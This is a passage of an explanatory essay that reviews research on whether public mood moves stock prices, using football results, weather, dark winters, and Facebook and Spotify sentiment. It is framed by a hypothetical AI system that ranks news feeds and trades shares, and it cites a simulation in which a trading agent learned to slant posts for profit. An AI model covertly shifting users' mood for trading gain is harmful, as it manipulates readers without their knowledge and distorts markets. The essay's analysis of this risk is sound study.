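# Could an Optimizing System Profit by Shifting Public Mood? The Size of the Effects

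## The question and the chain of effects it depends on

Economists have long suspected that share prices respond to investors' feelings as well as company earnings. Keynes wrote of "animal spirits" in 1936, and behavioural finance has since tried to measure them. Feeds and chatbots now reach a large part of the population, and some of the programs that choose posts or place trades are optimizers, which search for the actions that score highest on a given objective. If mood moves prices and an optimizer can move mood, then making people a little happier or gloomier could become an instrumental strategy, meaning one used because it helps to reach another goal, in this case profit.

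Suppose a firm runs a single system that trades shares and also ranks the posts that 50 million people read each morning. Its objective is trading profit, and it has no instructions about readers' feelings. One evening it buys shares. The next morning it puts slightly more cheerful posts at the top of every feed, and that afternoon it sells after prices have risen slightly. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, built a small, similar system in a simulated market, where a trading program learned to raise its profit by setting the tone of posts. The only reader of those posts was another program, so the simulation did not test any effect on human mood.

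For the imagined system to come out ahead, all of the following have to hold:

1. The system reaches enough people, and among them enough of the people whose decisions count (for shares, investors).
2. What it shows them shifts their mood.
3. The shift changes what they do. They buy, sell, spend or vote differently.
4. Enough of them change in the same direction at the same time to move a price or some other outcome.
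5. The system captures the gain, which means holding the right position before the move and getting out in time.
6. The gain exceeds the cost, including trading fees, readers who leave, legal risk and whatever else the system could have done with the same influence.

The effects multiply, so if any one link is near zero, the product is too, however strong the others are. Hardly any study covers the whole chain. *Investor Sentiment in the Stock Market* (Baker and Wurgler, 2007) describes the middle of it, from investors' beliefs to their trades to mistaken prices, and points out that other factors complicate measurement at every stage. People behave differently from how they answer surveys. Every purchase is also somebody's sale, so researchers can detect irrational optimism in trading records only after deciding which traders are irrational. Prices mostly reflect companies' real prospects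 and, to a lesser extent, investors' feelings.

### Mood, emotion, sentiment and belief

Mood here means a diffuse good or bad feeling that lasts hours to weeks and is not about any one thing. An emotion is about something specific, such as anger at a referee or relief that a test came back clear. Psychologists have debated the distinction for decades. Lane (2026), in *Distinguishing Mood and Emotion*, recounts a review in which Beedie and colleagues examined more than 100 academic definitions and asked 106 people how they told the two apart. Scholars and laypeople largely agreed that emotions are short and follow an identifiable event, while moods last longer and have no clear cause. In practice the two overlap, and an athlete who has been irritable with fatigue all day can also be furious about one decision.

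Mood matters for markets because it affects judgements about things that did not cause it. In *Affect, risk perception and future optimism after the tsunami disaster*, Västfjäll, Peters and Slovic (2008) call a feeling "integral affect" if it is aroused by the thing a person is judging, and "incidental affect" if it comes from something else. When someone is deciding whether to buy an oil company's shares, dislike of the company is integral and gloom from a wet morning is incidental. The usual explanation for the influence of incidental affect is misattribution, in which people consult their feelings about the thing they are judging and mistake a leftover mood for a reaction to it.

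A few months after the 2004 tsunami, in which more than six hundred Swedes died or went missing, Västfjäll and colleagues asked about half of 105 Swedish students to write down the first three images that the word "tsunami" brought to mind. The others did the same for the word "round". The tsunami group then rated their own well-being lower and saw their futures as more limited (4.80 against 3.22 on a seven-point scale), a big difference for such a small prompt. But the prompt made students think of sudden death as well as lowering their mood, so mood may not account for the whole difference.

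The influence of mood on judgement is also fairly easy to remove. In a 1983 experiment by Schwarz and Clore, which the same paper describes, good or bad moods caused by the weather affected people's judgements of how well their lives were going. A simple reminder about the weather removed this effect. The mood stayed, but people no longer treated it as evidence. Anyone hoping to influence decisions through mood would therefore depend on people not recognising its source. This condition may be easy to meet, since *Affective Influences on the Intensity of Mental Effort* notes that people are usually unaware of what caused their moods.

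Baker and Wurgler define investor sentiment as a belief about future cash flows and investment risks that the facts at hand do not justify. Sentiment in this sense is different from mood. An investor in a bad mood can still be far too optimistic about a technology share because a friend made money on it. Mood is one possible cause of sentiment, along with stock tips, overconfidence and recent price rises.

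Belief in a false report can also move prices, and many discussions of market manipulation fail to distinguish it from mood. On the morning of 7 April 2025 an anonymous account on X posted that Kevin Hassett, director of the US National Economic Council, had said President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Fortune (2025) reported that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose by over 7 per cent and then lost nearly all of the gain when the White House called the rumour fake. People bought because they thought tariffs were about to be paused, which was a reason to buy whatever their mood.

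Forgery works the same way. *Man Used ChatGPT to Fake £154 Million Oil Company Takeover* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that Christopher Woolcott admitted creating fake documents and identities, with guidance from ChatGPT, to promote a bogus takeover of the oil company Touchstone Exploration. It says he hoped to double the value of shares worth nearly £70,000. Even the program in Byrd's simulation mostly falls in this category, since its posts praised or criticized particular shares. Such cases are good evidence that false or slanted information can make money, but very weak evidence about whether making people happier can.

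### Basis points, abnormal returns and two kinds of standard deviation

Researchers usually state small price effects in basis points. One basis point is one hundredth of one per cent, so 11 basis points on $1 billion is $1.1 million. The false tariff report moved the S&P 500 by more than 700 basis points.

An abnormal return is the part of a price change left over after a researcher removes the known influences. London Business School's *Can a football result move markets?* (2026) describes how the finance professor Alex Edmans and two co-authors studied national stock markets after football matches, allowing for the performance of the world market, earlier returns, the day of the week and the season. As a hypothetical example, if a researcher would expect a fall of 0.5 per cent from those influences and the market falls by 0.8 per cent, the abnormal return is minus 0.3 per cent, or minus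 30 basis points. Any influence the researcher leaves out remains in the abnormal return and can be mistaken for an effect of mood.

The unit for changes in mood is the standard deviation, which measures typical spread around an average. There are two kinds here, and they are easy to confuse. The individual standard deviation, which most experiments use, describes how much people differ from one another. The day-to-day standard deviation describes how much the average mood of a whole population varies between days, and it is far smaller.

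To see why, suppose a million people rate their mood from 0 to 10, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points. Lasting differences in temperament don't change the average from day to day, because the same people are in it every day. Private ups and downs nearly cancel out. Even if every rating were an independent draw with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average would have a standard deviation of only 2 ÷ √1,000,000, or 0.002 points. The average moves mainly because of things that affect everyone together, such as weekends, weather and national news. Suppose these give it a day-to-day standard deviation of 0.05 points.

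If a feed raises everyone's mood by 0.04 points, nobody would notice, since this is one fiftieth of the individual standard deviation. But because everyone's mood shifts in the same direction, the shifts don't cancel out, and the average also rises by 0.04. That is 0.8 of a day-to-day standard deviation, enough to make an average day happier than almost four days in five. Multiplying an effect in individual standard deviations by the ratio of the two spreads, which is 40 in this example, converts it to day-to-day standard deviations. If only one person in ten sees the altered feed, the effect falls to 0.08 of a day-to-day standard deviation.

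Studies of markets tend to use the day-to-day unit. Karabulut (2013), in *Can Facebook Predict Stock Market Activity?*, used Facebook's former Gross National Happiness index, a daily measure of positive minus negative words in status updates. A rise of one standard deviation in the index was associated with a rise of 11.23 basis points in American shares the next day, compared with an average daily return of 0.6 basis points. This figure may not show how much share prices would move if a change to a feed raised the index, because whatever makes a day naturally happy may also move prices by itself. For example, people write "Happy New Year" at a time when shares also tend to do well. When Karabulut left out the days around New Year, the index no longer predicted returns to a statistically significant degree.

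### Why a price can stay wrong

Even if a good mood makes many people buy, the price may not move for long. Milton Friedman and Eugene Fama defended the older view that better-informed traders would sell to the cheerful buyers, push the price back to its proper level and take their money. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) is the best-known reply. It defines noise traders as investors who trade on something other than information about value, and its model shows how they can move a price even when everyone else knows they are mistaken.

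The model has two assets that pay the same certain dividend. People can freely turn goods into the safe asset and back, so its price is always 1. The other asset exists in a fixed quantity, and its price depends on what buyers will pay. If nobody were confused, its price would also be 1. Investors buy when young and must sell one period later to the next generation.

Some of these investors are arbitrageurs, who correctly judge the likely price next period. The rest are noise traders, who guess too high or too low by an amount that varies randomly from period to period. All the noise traders of one generation make the same error, which a shared mood could cause. If their errors were independent, the overoptimistic would buy from the overpessimistic and the price would change little, much as private moods cancel in an average.

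Both groups dislike risk, so they buy more when they expect a higher return and less when the price is more volatile. An arbitrageur who sees the asset selling too cheaply buys only a limited amount, because the next generation of noise traders may be even more pessimistic when the arbitrageur has to sell, pushing the price lower. De Long and colleagues call this danger noise trader risk. Because the dividend is certain, the changing opinions of other traders are the only source of risk in the model.

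Setting total demand equal to supply gives the price:

price = 1 + n(e − a)/(1 + r) + na/r − 2gn²v/[r(1 + r)²]

Here n is the noise traders' share of all investors, e their error this period, a their average error, v the variance of the error, r the dividend and g a measure of how much investors dislike risk. The first term, 1, is the correct price. A passing mood would change the second term. If noise traders are a fifth of investors, the dividend is 0.05, and optimism raises their error 0.01 above its average, the price rises by 0.2 × 0.01 ÷ 1.05, or about 19 basis points. The third term reflects lasting optimism or pessimism. The last term is the discount investors demand because noise traders' errors are unpredictable, and it applies even if noise traders are right on average.

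In a later version of the model, part of each error persists into the next period. If nine tenths persists, the same burst of optimism moves the price seven times as far, because today's buyers can expect to sell to people who are still too optimistic. The effect can also be large when there are few arbitrageurs. If most investors hold a constant share of their wealth in stocks and never bet against anyone, few are left to absorb the noise traders' orders, so even a small group of noise traders can have a large effect.

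Limits to arbitrage are the costs and risks that stop informed traders from correcting a price immediately. Baker and Wurgler add practical limits, such as the expense of selling short (betting on a fall) and clients who withdraw their money when a price is most wrong. These limits are strongest for small, young, volatile and unprofitable companies, which are also the hardest to value, so sentiment should move their shares most. Safe shares may even fall as optimism rises, if investors leave them for more exciting ones, and an index of the whole market would then show little effect. A trader acting on shifts in mood would therefore find the largest effects in shares that are expensive to trade.

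This argument is hard to apply to mood because, according to De Long and colleagues, noise trader risk deters arbitrage only when the errors last about as long as the arbitrageurs' horizon, or longer. A mood that lifts within days should not deter a fund that can wait a month. A brief mood effect may instead escape arbitrage because it is small. Traders have to distinguish it from ordinary price movements, and trading costs can then use up the profit. These obstacles also limit what a manipulator could earn. A system that had caused the shift would know about its own influence in advance, unlike other traders, but it would still face every other influence on mood.

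In *Giving Content to Investor Sentiment*, Tetlock describes the pattern that the theory predicts after a sudden wave of pessimism. Noise traders sell to arbitrageurs, so prices dip and trading volume rises, and later the pessimism fades and prices recover. A wave of optimism should also raise volume, but prices should rise and then fall back. Economists call the return a reversal and take it as a sign that the first move was a mistake. Genuine bad news should lower the price permanently, and news that investors already know should have no effect.

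The pattern doesn't show how mood affects prices and volume. They would behave the same way if people suddenly became more afraid of risk without changing what they expect companies to earn, and Tetlock leaves the choice between the two explanations to the reader. The difference hardly matters to a trader seeking profit, but the timing of the reversal does, because a system that bought before lifting the mood would have to sell before the price came back down.

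## How much prices move after football defeats, sunshine and dark winters

Share prices and public mood often fall together, because bad economic news lowers both. To isolate the effect of mood on prices, researchers look for an event that changes how people feel but not what companies are worth, then measure the abnormal return on the next trading day.

Edmans, García and Norli (2007), in *Sports Sentiment and Stock Returns*, chose international football because they wanted an event that strongly affects mood, reaches a large part of the population and affects most people in a country the same way, as they explain in a draft with the same title (Edmans, García and Norli, 2005). Italy's matches in the last rounds of a major tournament draw an average domestic television audience of over 20 million. Hospital admissions for heart attacks rose by 25 per cent over the three days from 30 June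 1998, when England lost to Argentina on penalties. Domestic investors owned at least 79 per cent of each of the world's five largest stock markets, according to a 1991 estimate, so the disappointed fans probably included many of the people whose trades set prices.

### Football defeats

The sample covers 1,162 matches played by 39 countries between 1973 and 2004, with 638 wins and 524 defeats. It includes the World Cup, the main continental championships and the more evenly matched qualifying games. Edmans and colleagues left out the United States and Canada, where other sports matter more.

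They worked in two stages. The first predicts each country's return from ordinary influences:

R = a + b₁R₋₁ + b₂M₋₁ + b₃M + b₄M₊₁ + b₅D + b₆H + e

R is today's return on the national share index and R₋₁ is yesterday's. M₋₁, M and M₊₁ are the returns on a world index yesterday, today and tomorrow, because some national markets move slightly before or after the rest of the world. D stands for the day of the week, and H marks days that follow a holiday. Whatever the equation fails to predict, e, is the abnormal return. The second stage relates it to football:

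e = c + wW + lL + u

W equals 1 on the first trading day after a win and 0 on all other days. L equals 1 on the first trading day after a defeat and 0 on all other days. The coefficients w and l are therefore the average abnormal returns after wins and defeats, compared with days that follow neither. The term u is the remaining noise.

There is a lot of noise. The first equation explains only about 15 per cent of the variation in returns, and on days without football the standard deviation of an index's return is 145 basis points. A single match says almost nothing, so everything depends on the averages:

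| Type of match | Wins | Abnormal return after a win (basis points) | Defeats | Abnormal return after a defeat (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Cup, elimination | 76 | +9.0 | 56 | −49.4 |
| World Cup, group | 115 | +0.7 | 81 | −38.0 |
| World Cup, close qualifying | 137 | −9.5 | 122 | −13.2 |
| Continental, elimination | 101 | +1.3 | 82 | −30.9 |
| Continental, group | 128 | +9.2 | 117 | −2.2 |
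| European Championship, close qualifying | 81 | +2.9 | 66 | −13.0 |
| All matches | 638 | +1.6 | 524 | −21.2 |

The best-known estimate is a 49 basis point fall in prices after a World Cup elimination defeat. It is based on 56 matches and has a standard error of about 18 basis points, so the data are compatible with a true fall of 14 to 85 basis points. The average fall across all 524 defeats is smaller but more precisely estimated.

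None of the gains after wins is statistically distinguishable from zero. Edmans and colleagues suggest this is because a win only takes a team to the next round, while a defeat can eliminate it, and because fans expect their team to win. If the same asymmetry holds for mood in general, a system seeking profit would do better to make people gloomy and bet on prices falling than to fill feeds with cheerful posts, as the imagined firm did.

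On the second trading day after a defeat, prices recovered by an average of 7 basis points, about a third of the initial fall, although this result was only marginally statistically significant.

The effect remained in several checks. World Cup matches cluster in a few weeks, so a bad day for shares everywhere could look like many separate reactions to football. Averaging the returns of all the losing countries on each date, to account for this, hardly changed the result. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of returns reduced the fall after defeats to about 18 basis points, so a few crashes did not produce the effect.

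Small companies' shares fell more after a defeat than large companies' shares, as one would expect if sentiment matters most where arbitrage is hardest. The fall was 0.245 of a standard deviation of daily returns for small companies and 0.093 for large ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the difference was only marginally significant and small companies' shares also fell by 0.141 of a standard deviation after wins, which one would not expect if fans' moods were moving prices.

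The results for other sports were similarly mixed. Edmans and colleagues added about 1,550 matches in cricket, rugby, ice hockey and basketball and found an average fall of 0.084 of a standard deviation, or roughly 12 basis points, after defeats. Cricket and basketball fit the theory well, but rugby does not, since the average return was about as bad after wins (minus 16 basis points) as after defeats (minus 15). The estimated effect of ice hockey defeats was positive.

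### Lost revenue, lost sleep and distraction

A defeat could lower the value of some companies, because fans buy fewer shirts, broadcasters sell less advertising, and unhappy employees may get less done. Edmans and colleagues think these losses are far too small to explain the fall in share prices. In November 2005, 40 basis points of the British stock market came to $11.5 billion, about three times the market value of all the clubs in the English Premier League.

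They also argue from the odds. Suppose the market is worth 100 basis points more if the national team wins than if it loses, and the team has a 62 per cent chance of winning, the average in the sample. Rational investors would price in 62 of those basis points before the match, so a defeat would remove 62 and a win would add the other 38. More generally, if p is the chance of a win, the fall after a defeat should be p/(1 − p) times the rise after a win, or about 1.6 times here. The measured fall was 13 times the measured rise.

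If investors were pricing in revenue, share prices should also have fallen further after a defeat when the team was the favourite. Edmans and colleagues found no such relationship. They calculated that, if the revenue theory were true, results this far from its predictions across all matches would arise by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. The same test on elimination matches alone did not reject the theory, but it covered only 297 matches.

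The lack of a relationship with the odds is also a slight problem for the mood explanation, since a surprising defeat ought to hurt more. Edmans and colleagues answer that nearly every defeat surprises fans. Before England played Brazil in the 2002 World Cup, 86 per cent of fans in a survey expected England to win, while bookmakers put the chance at 42 per cent.

Tiredness is a better rival explanation than revenue. *Sleeplessness, distraction and stock market performance* uses the fact that World Cup matches are played overnight in some time zones and during trading hours in others. It reports a return of minus 26 basis points for a day of sleeplessness and minus 22 for distraction. Each effect is as large as the average effect of a defeat and could occur without anyone being sad. But the winners' supporters lose sleep too, so tiredness alone can't explain why prices fell only after defeats.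 Edmans and colleagues also found no reliable drop in trading volume the next day, which they would have expected if hung-over investors had stayed away from the market.

Distraction does affect markets during a match. In *Distraction and Stock Return Synchronicity*, Ehrmann and Jansen studied 734 shares in 19 countries and found that they moved more closely together during international matches, which suggests that investors were paying less attention to news about individual companies. But Edmans and colleagues measured returns on the day after the match, when most of that distraction should have been over.

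### How publication bias inflates the average

Small decisions about data can create an effect of this size. Ashton and colleagues reported in 2003 that the results of England's football team strongly affected the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies. Klein, Zwergel and Fock (2009), in *Reconsidering the Impact of National Soccer Results on the FTSE 100*, rebuilt the study and found several mistakes. The data included a return of zero on public holidays, when nobody could trade. England's defeat on penalties in the 1996 European Championship semi-final was listed as a draw, apparently because someone copied the result from a website and missed an asterisk.

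Klein and colleagues also disagreed with Ashton and colleagues about when investors learned some of the results. England beat Argentina in Japan in 2002 while the London market was still open, so they used that day's return instead of the next day's. Changing the day for only two of 13 wins reduced the average return after a win from 18 basis points to 2. After all the corrections, only the fall after defeats in the final stages of tournaments remained significant.

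Mistakes like these can make an estimate too high or too low, but publication bias makes effects look larger than they are, because striking results are more likely to be reported. It can arise because journals reject dull findings or because researchers keep adjusting a model until the expected effect appears.

When researchers report only statistically significant results, published estimates tend to be larger where their standard errors are larger. A standard error measures how far an estimate would typically stray from the truth by chance, and it is larger in smaller studies. Suppose football has no effect on shares, but researchers report only significant falls, meaning those of about twice the standard error or more. They would then report a large study with a standard error of 10 basis points only if it found a fall of about 20 or more, and a small study with a standard error of 30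 only if it found a fall of about 60 or more. If they reported everything, the small studies' results would be more scattered, but they would fall evenly on both sides of the truth and have the same average as the large studies' results.

Geyer-Klingeberg, Hang and colleagues (2018), in *Do stock markets react to soccer games?*, looked for this trace in 1,126 estimates from 37 studies. They fitted the line

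estimate = b₀ + b₁ × standard error

and gave the most weight to the most precise estimates. The slope, b₁, measures the bias. The intercept, b₀, is the result one would expect from a study so large that its standard error was zero, and so it serves as the corrected effect.

For defeats of national teams, they had 202 estimates from 10 studies, with a simple average of minus 33 basis points. The slope was minus 1.02 and the intercept minus 4.6. The line therefore predicts a reported fall of about 15 basis points from a study with a standard error of 10, and about 35 from one with a standard error of 30. The corrected effect, which rounds to minus 5 basis points, has a standard error of nearly 5 itself, so it is not significantly different from zero. The corrected effect of a win was plus 4, also not significant. (For football clubs' matches, the corrected effect of a defeat was a significant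 minus 39 basis points, but most of those estimates concern the clubs' own shares, and a defeat can cost a club real money.)

The correction may go too far. In the table of Edmans and colleagues, the biggest fall follows the 56 World Cup eliminations and has a standard error of 18 basis points, while the average fall for all 524 defeats is smaller and has a standard error of about 6. Important matches are rare, so estimates of their effect are imprecise. If they also have larger effects, a line fitted through the results will slope as it would under publication bias, even if no results were withheld. Geyer-Klingeberg and colleagues partly addressed this with a fuller regression that allowed for the importance of the match, the period and the methods used. The slope shrank to minus 0.61 but remained significant, and important matches had no larger effect than others.

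The same regression suggests how much the estimates depend on analysts' technical choices. Studies that controlled for the day of the week reported falls about 21 basis points larger, and those that controlled for the previous day's return reported falls 19 basis points smaller. Each difference is about as large as the average effect that Edmans and colleagues found.

The corrected figure of 5 basis points describes a typical defeat, and only 22 per cent of the estimates behind it concern highly important matches. The figure of 49 is for elimination from the World Cup, perhaps the most upsetting result in the sport. A fairer comparison is with the 21 basis points that Edmans and colleagues found for all defeats. That is still about four times the corrected figure, and the meta-analysis gives good reason to think the smaller number is nearer the truth for ordinary defeats. It is weaker evidence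 about the rare and painful ones.

### World Cup matches in recent markets

Newer data also point to a small effect. Powell's *The World Cup stock market effect* describes a 2026 working paper by Daniel Gatto, *The Reach of the World Cup Distraction Effect*. Gatto calculated that 20 national indices returned an average of half a basis point on the day after their country's team lost (p = 0.96). These figures imply a standard error of roughly 10 basis points, so the result is consistent with an average fall of 5 or even 15 basis points, but not with one near 49.

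Most of Gatto's paper concerns distraction during matches in the markets where most of the world's trading takes place. Across 11 instruments, including cryptocurrencies and share futures, trading volume was 2.3 per cent higher during matches, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. An earlier study by Ehrmann and Jansen found that volume on a country's own exchange fell by up to 48 per cent while its team was playing. Gatto had no minute-by-minute data for those local exchanges and does not claim to overturn that result.

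Gatto did find a way researchers can produce such an effect by accident. A standard measure of how closely markets move together falls during matches, but this seems to reflect which markets are open at that hour rather than distracted traders. The fall disappeared when he held the set of open markets fixed. A simulation with no real effect still produced a significant fall in all 400 runs.

Geyer-Klingeberg and colleagues found that the fall in prices after a football defeat was 11 basis points smaller in studies of more recent periods, even after allowing for publication bias. So far, then, the football results don't support what Edmans told London Business School, which is that sentiment should matter more today than when he did the original work. His argument is still plausible, because companies' values now depend more on hopes about things that are hard to price, such as space exploration,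 and more amateurs trade through apps.

One possible reason for the decline is that traders learn about a pattern and their trades remove it. Powell cites a 2016 study by McLean and Pontiff of 97 published ways to predict share returns, in which the returns from using them were 58 per cent lower after publication. Edmans and colleagues sketched a strategy of betting against both countries' indices before an important match, since the loser's should fall and the winner's should barely move. They added that such matches are too rare for a fund to trade on them alone, and that the largest effects are in shares of small companies, which are difficult to bet against.

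### Sunshine

Weather changes every day, so it provides far more observations than football. In *Good Day Sunshine*, Hirshleifer and Shumway (2003) compared share returns in 26 countries from 1982 to 1997 with morning cloud cover in the city of each country's main exchange. They subtracted the normal cloud cover for the time of year so that differences between summer and winter returns would not look like an effect of sunshine. Returns were higher on days with sunnier mornings. Rain and snow made no difference once sunshine was accounted for.

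In New York, the annualized return was 24.8 per cent on perfectly clear days and 8.7 per cent on completely overcast ones. Spread over about 250 trading days, the difference is some 6 basis points a day. If daily returns have a standard deviation of 100 basis points, and half of all days are clear and half overcast, it takes about 18 years of data to distinguish a difference of 6 basis points from chance. Hirshleifer and Shumway found that a trader with very low costs could have profited from the pattern, but that fairly modest costs would have wiped out the gains because the strategy requires so many trades.

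In *Does the Weather Influence Global Stock Returns?*, Dong and Tremblay (2021) extended the research to 49 countries and to wind, rain, snow and temperature as well as sunshine. They found widespread effects that varied with the season and the climate. This variation makes some sense, since sunshine is more welcome in a cold January than in a heatwave. But it also makes the theory harder to refute, because researchers who examine five kinds of weather in several seasons and climates will find some correlations by chance.

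Kim (2017) argues in *Stock Returns and Investors' Mood* that the sunshine effect is entirely spurious. His main objection is that weather studies use huge samples but keep the usual threshold for statistical significance, so even a trivial correlation passes. He applied the same research design to the daily number of sunspots, which no investor notices, and found that it was a highly significant predictor of share returns, though the size of the effect was negligible. This doesn't prove that the sunshine effect is false, but it means that a low p-value is poor evidence for it.

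### Dark winters

Seasonal affective disorder is a form of depression that returns each year, usually as the nights grow longer. Kamstra, Kramer and Levi (2003) proposed in *Winter Blues* that it moves whole stock markets. Depressed people tend to avoid risk, so the theory predicts that affected investors will sell shares as the days shorten in autumn, holding prices down, and buy again as daylight returns after the winter solstice, pushing prices up. Returns should therefore be low in autumn and high in winter.

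Kamstra and colleagues found this pattern in several countries. It appeared to be stronger far from the equator, and in the southern hemisphere it came six months later, as the seasons do. These findings are the best arguments for the hypothesis, because we would not expect a cause tied to the calendar, such as the end of the tax year, to shift with the seasons between hemispheres.

Many things follow the same smooth yearly cycle as daylight, which makes the effect of daylight hard to isolate. *Is It the Weather?* (Jacobsen and Marquering, 2008) confirmed that shares in many countries do worse in summer and autumn than in winter and spring, but found little evidence that daylight or temperature was the cause. A variable that simply distinguished the two halves of the year described the pattern best. *Sentiment and Stock Returns* (Kelly and Meschke, 2010) argued that the original result came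 from the overlap between two variables in the regression, the length of the night and a marker for autumn, together with high returns around the turn of the year. Kamstra and colleagues defended their work in a 2012 reply.

Even if the hypothesis about dark winters is right, it concerns a clinical condition that builds up over months and makes people more afraid of risk. A small, temporary change in the mood of healthy investors may have no such effect.

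### Whether weather changes mood at all

All of this research assumes that weather changes how people feel. In Schwarz and Clore's experiment, weather affected people's judgements of their own lives unless somebody reminded them of the weather, but the sample was small. *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?* (Lucas and Lawless, 2013) compared the life satisfaction of more than a million Americans over five years with the weather on the day each person answered, and found no reliable effect.

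Life satisfaction differs from mood, since a person can enjoy a sunny morning without changing their opinion of their life. *The Effects of Weather on Daily Mood* (Denissen and colleagues, 2008) measured mood more directly, using online diaries kept by 1,233 people in Germany. Temperature, wind and sunlight affected negative feelings, but the average effect was very small. The evidence that dark winters worsen mood is no stronger. *Major Depression With Seasonal Variation* (Traffanstedt and colleagues, 2016) analysed a survey of 34,294 American adults and found no relationship between symptoms of depression and the season, latitude or amount of sunlight.

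As with the altered feed, sunshine may change mood too little for any individual to notice, yet the change may still be large when measured in day-to-day standard deviations. But a survey of a million people should be good at detecting a small, shared change like this. It is at least as likely that weather has little effect on mood and that the extra 6 basis points on sunny days have another cause or are due to chance.

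### A plausible range

Estimates of the effect of a typical football defeat range from about 5 basis points, where the true effect may be zero, to 21. Elimination from the World Cup may lower a market by around 50 basis points, but that figure comes from only 56 matches, and the average effect reported in this literature has been several times too large. In New York, the best-documented exchange, the difference between a clear and an overcast day is about 6 basis points and may be zero. A range of 0 to 20 basis points is therefore reasonable for an ordinary mood shift across a whole country, with 50 as an upper figure for a national disappointment.

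Only the football figures come from events that clearly make people feel worse. A fan knows that the team has lost and may talk about it all the next day, but users probably would not notice a slightly gloomier selection of posts. This makes a feed more like the weather, whose effects on both mood and prices are still in doubt.

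## How closely prices follow the mood in posts, songs and news

Important football defeats are rare, and weather may hardly change mood at all. Since about 2010, researchers have also measured a population's mood every day from what people write, listen to or read, and compared it with share prices. This gives them an observation for every trading day, and they don't have to guess which events upset people. But yesterday's share prices can easily change the tone of people's posts, so these studies lose the main advantage of using football results, which share prices cannot affect.

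### Turning status updates into an index

Facebook's data team built the Gross National Happiness index from status updates, the short messages that users wrote in reply to the question "What's on your mind?" A program checked each word against lists of positive and negative words. The update "I had a good day" has five words, one of them positive, so it scores 0.20 for positivity and 0 for negativity. As Karabulut explains, Facebook combined the scores of all the updates from one day into a single number:

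GNH = (p − p̄)/σₚ − (n − n̄)/σₙ

Here p is the frequency of positive words on that day, p̄ is its average over the whole period, and σₚ is the standard deviation of the daily frequency. The symbols n, n̄ and σₙ are the same quantities for negative words.

Suppose positive words make up 5 per cent of all words on an average day, with a standard deviation (σₚ) of 0.1 percentage points, and negative words make up 2 per cent, with a standard deviation (σₙ) of 0.05 percentage points. On a day with 5.1 per cent positive and 1.95 per cent negative words, the index is 1 + 1 = 2. That is an unusually cheerful day, but it differs from the average by only one extra positive word in every thousand and one fewer negative word in every two thousand. The index is this sensitive because σₚ and σₙ measure how much the whole population's vocabulary varies between days, not how much people differ from one another.

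Karabulut also removed the usual differences between weekdays and between months, and subtracted the average of the previous 20 trading days. The results are therefore about days that were happier or gloomier than the recent norm.

It isn't clear that the index measured mood. It followed a weekly cycle and rose on public holidays, as one would expect of mood, and earlier research had found that happier people use more positive words. But people also write "Happy Thanksgiving" when they are unhappy. In *Can Well-Being be Measured Using Facebook Status Updates?*, Wang, Kosinski and colleagues (2012) gave a standard life satisfaction questionnaire to an average of 34 Facebook users every day for a year. The correlation between the answers and the index was negative but not significant, and life satisfaction was higher when updates contained more negative words. They concluded that the index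 was not a valid measure of mood or well-being.

This test was weaker than it sounds, because life satisfaction is not the same as mood and 34 people are very few. In the earlier example of a million people, the day-to-day standard deviation was one fortieth of the individual one. The average of 34 answers has a random error of about a sixth of an individual standard deviation, nearly seven times as large as the daily changes it had to detect. On those assumptions, even a perfect index of national mood would have a correlation of only about 0.14 with the daily survey. The result for negative words is harder to explain away. Karabulut also found that the index tended to fall when a monthly survey of American consumer confidence rose (a correlation of −0.29), though the sample was small.

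### Facebook posts and the next day's prices

The index predicted returns for a while, whatever it measured. Karabulut related each day's return to the index's values on the previous five days, using 1,090 trading days from January 2008 to April 2012 and controlling for past returns, volatility, the weather and the state of the economy. The rise of 11.23 basis points after a day one standard deviation happier than usual has a standard error of about 5, so the data are compatible with anything from 2 to 21. The estimates for Britain and Germany, each based on the country's own index, were similar at 11.85 and 13.96. These are useful checks, but they aren't independent, because the three stock markets tend to move together and all went through the same financial crisis.

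Prices later fell back, as the theory of noise traders predicts. In weekly data, prices rose 34 basis points in the week after a one-standard-deviation rise in the index, then fell 62 basis points over the next two weeks. The difference in size between the gain and the loss was not statistically significant.

Timing may explain some of the daily effect. Facebook calculated the index after the American market had closed, so good news in the evening could make that day's posts more cheerful and raise share prices the next morning. To reduce this problem, Karabulut measured returns only from market open to close. The effect fell to between 5 and 6 basis points in three funds that track American share indices. It was marginally significant in two of them and not significant in the third, which tracks the S&P 500.

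The results also differ from those for football. Positive words predicted returns and negative words did not, whereas share prices fell after defeats and barely moved after wins. If investors' moods caused both patterns, one would expect the same kind of mood, good or bad, to have the larger effect in both.

Siganos, Vagenas-Nanos and Verwijmeren (2014), in *Facebook's daily sentiment and international stock markets*, extended the research to 20 countries. Returns were higher on happier days, and the relationship reversed over the following weeks. They also compared Sunday's index with Monday's returns. Stock exchanges in most countries are closed on Sundays, so Monday's prices cannot have caused Sunday's mood, and Siganos and colleagues took the correlation as a sign that mood affects prices.

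The Sunday test rules out the simplest form of reverse causation, in which people are happy because their shares are rising that day, but it leaves open the possibility of a shared cause. If a bank fails or a war breaks out on a Saturday, people will write gloomier posts on Sunday and shares will fall on Monday, even if no investor's mood affects any trade.

### The songs people play

A list of happy words in English may not work as well in Finnish or Japanese, so *Music Sentiment and Stock Returns Around the World* (Edmans, Fernandez-Perez and colleagues, 2022) measured mood with songs instead. It used the 200 most-played songs on Spotify each day in each of 40 countries from 2017 to 2020. Spotify scores every song from 0 to 1 for "valence", or how positive it sounds. Music experts rated 5,000 songs, and a machine-learning program trained on their ratings scored the rest. The score covers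 only the music, so "Born in the USA" counts as cheerful despite its lyrics.

The measure for a country is the average valence of its top songs, weighted by how often people played them:

average valence = Σ(plays × valence) ÷ Σ(plays)

If people play a sad song with a valence of 0.2 three million times and a cheerful one with a valence of 0.8 one million times, the average valence per play is 0.35. Edmans and colleagues then looked at how this average changed from week to week.

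Edmans and colleagues cite psychological experiments in which people mostly chose music that matched their mood. If sad people instead played happy songs to cheer themselves up, happier songs would indicate a worse mood. The researchers also found that the songs people played became less positive in cloudy weather, in the months when mood usually declines, and when governments tightened COVID-19 restrictions. The result for COVID-19 restrictions is the most convincing of these, because there are doubts about whether weather and seasons affect mood.

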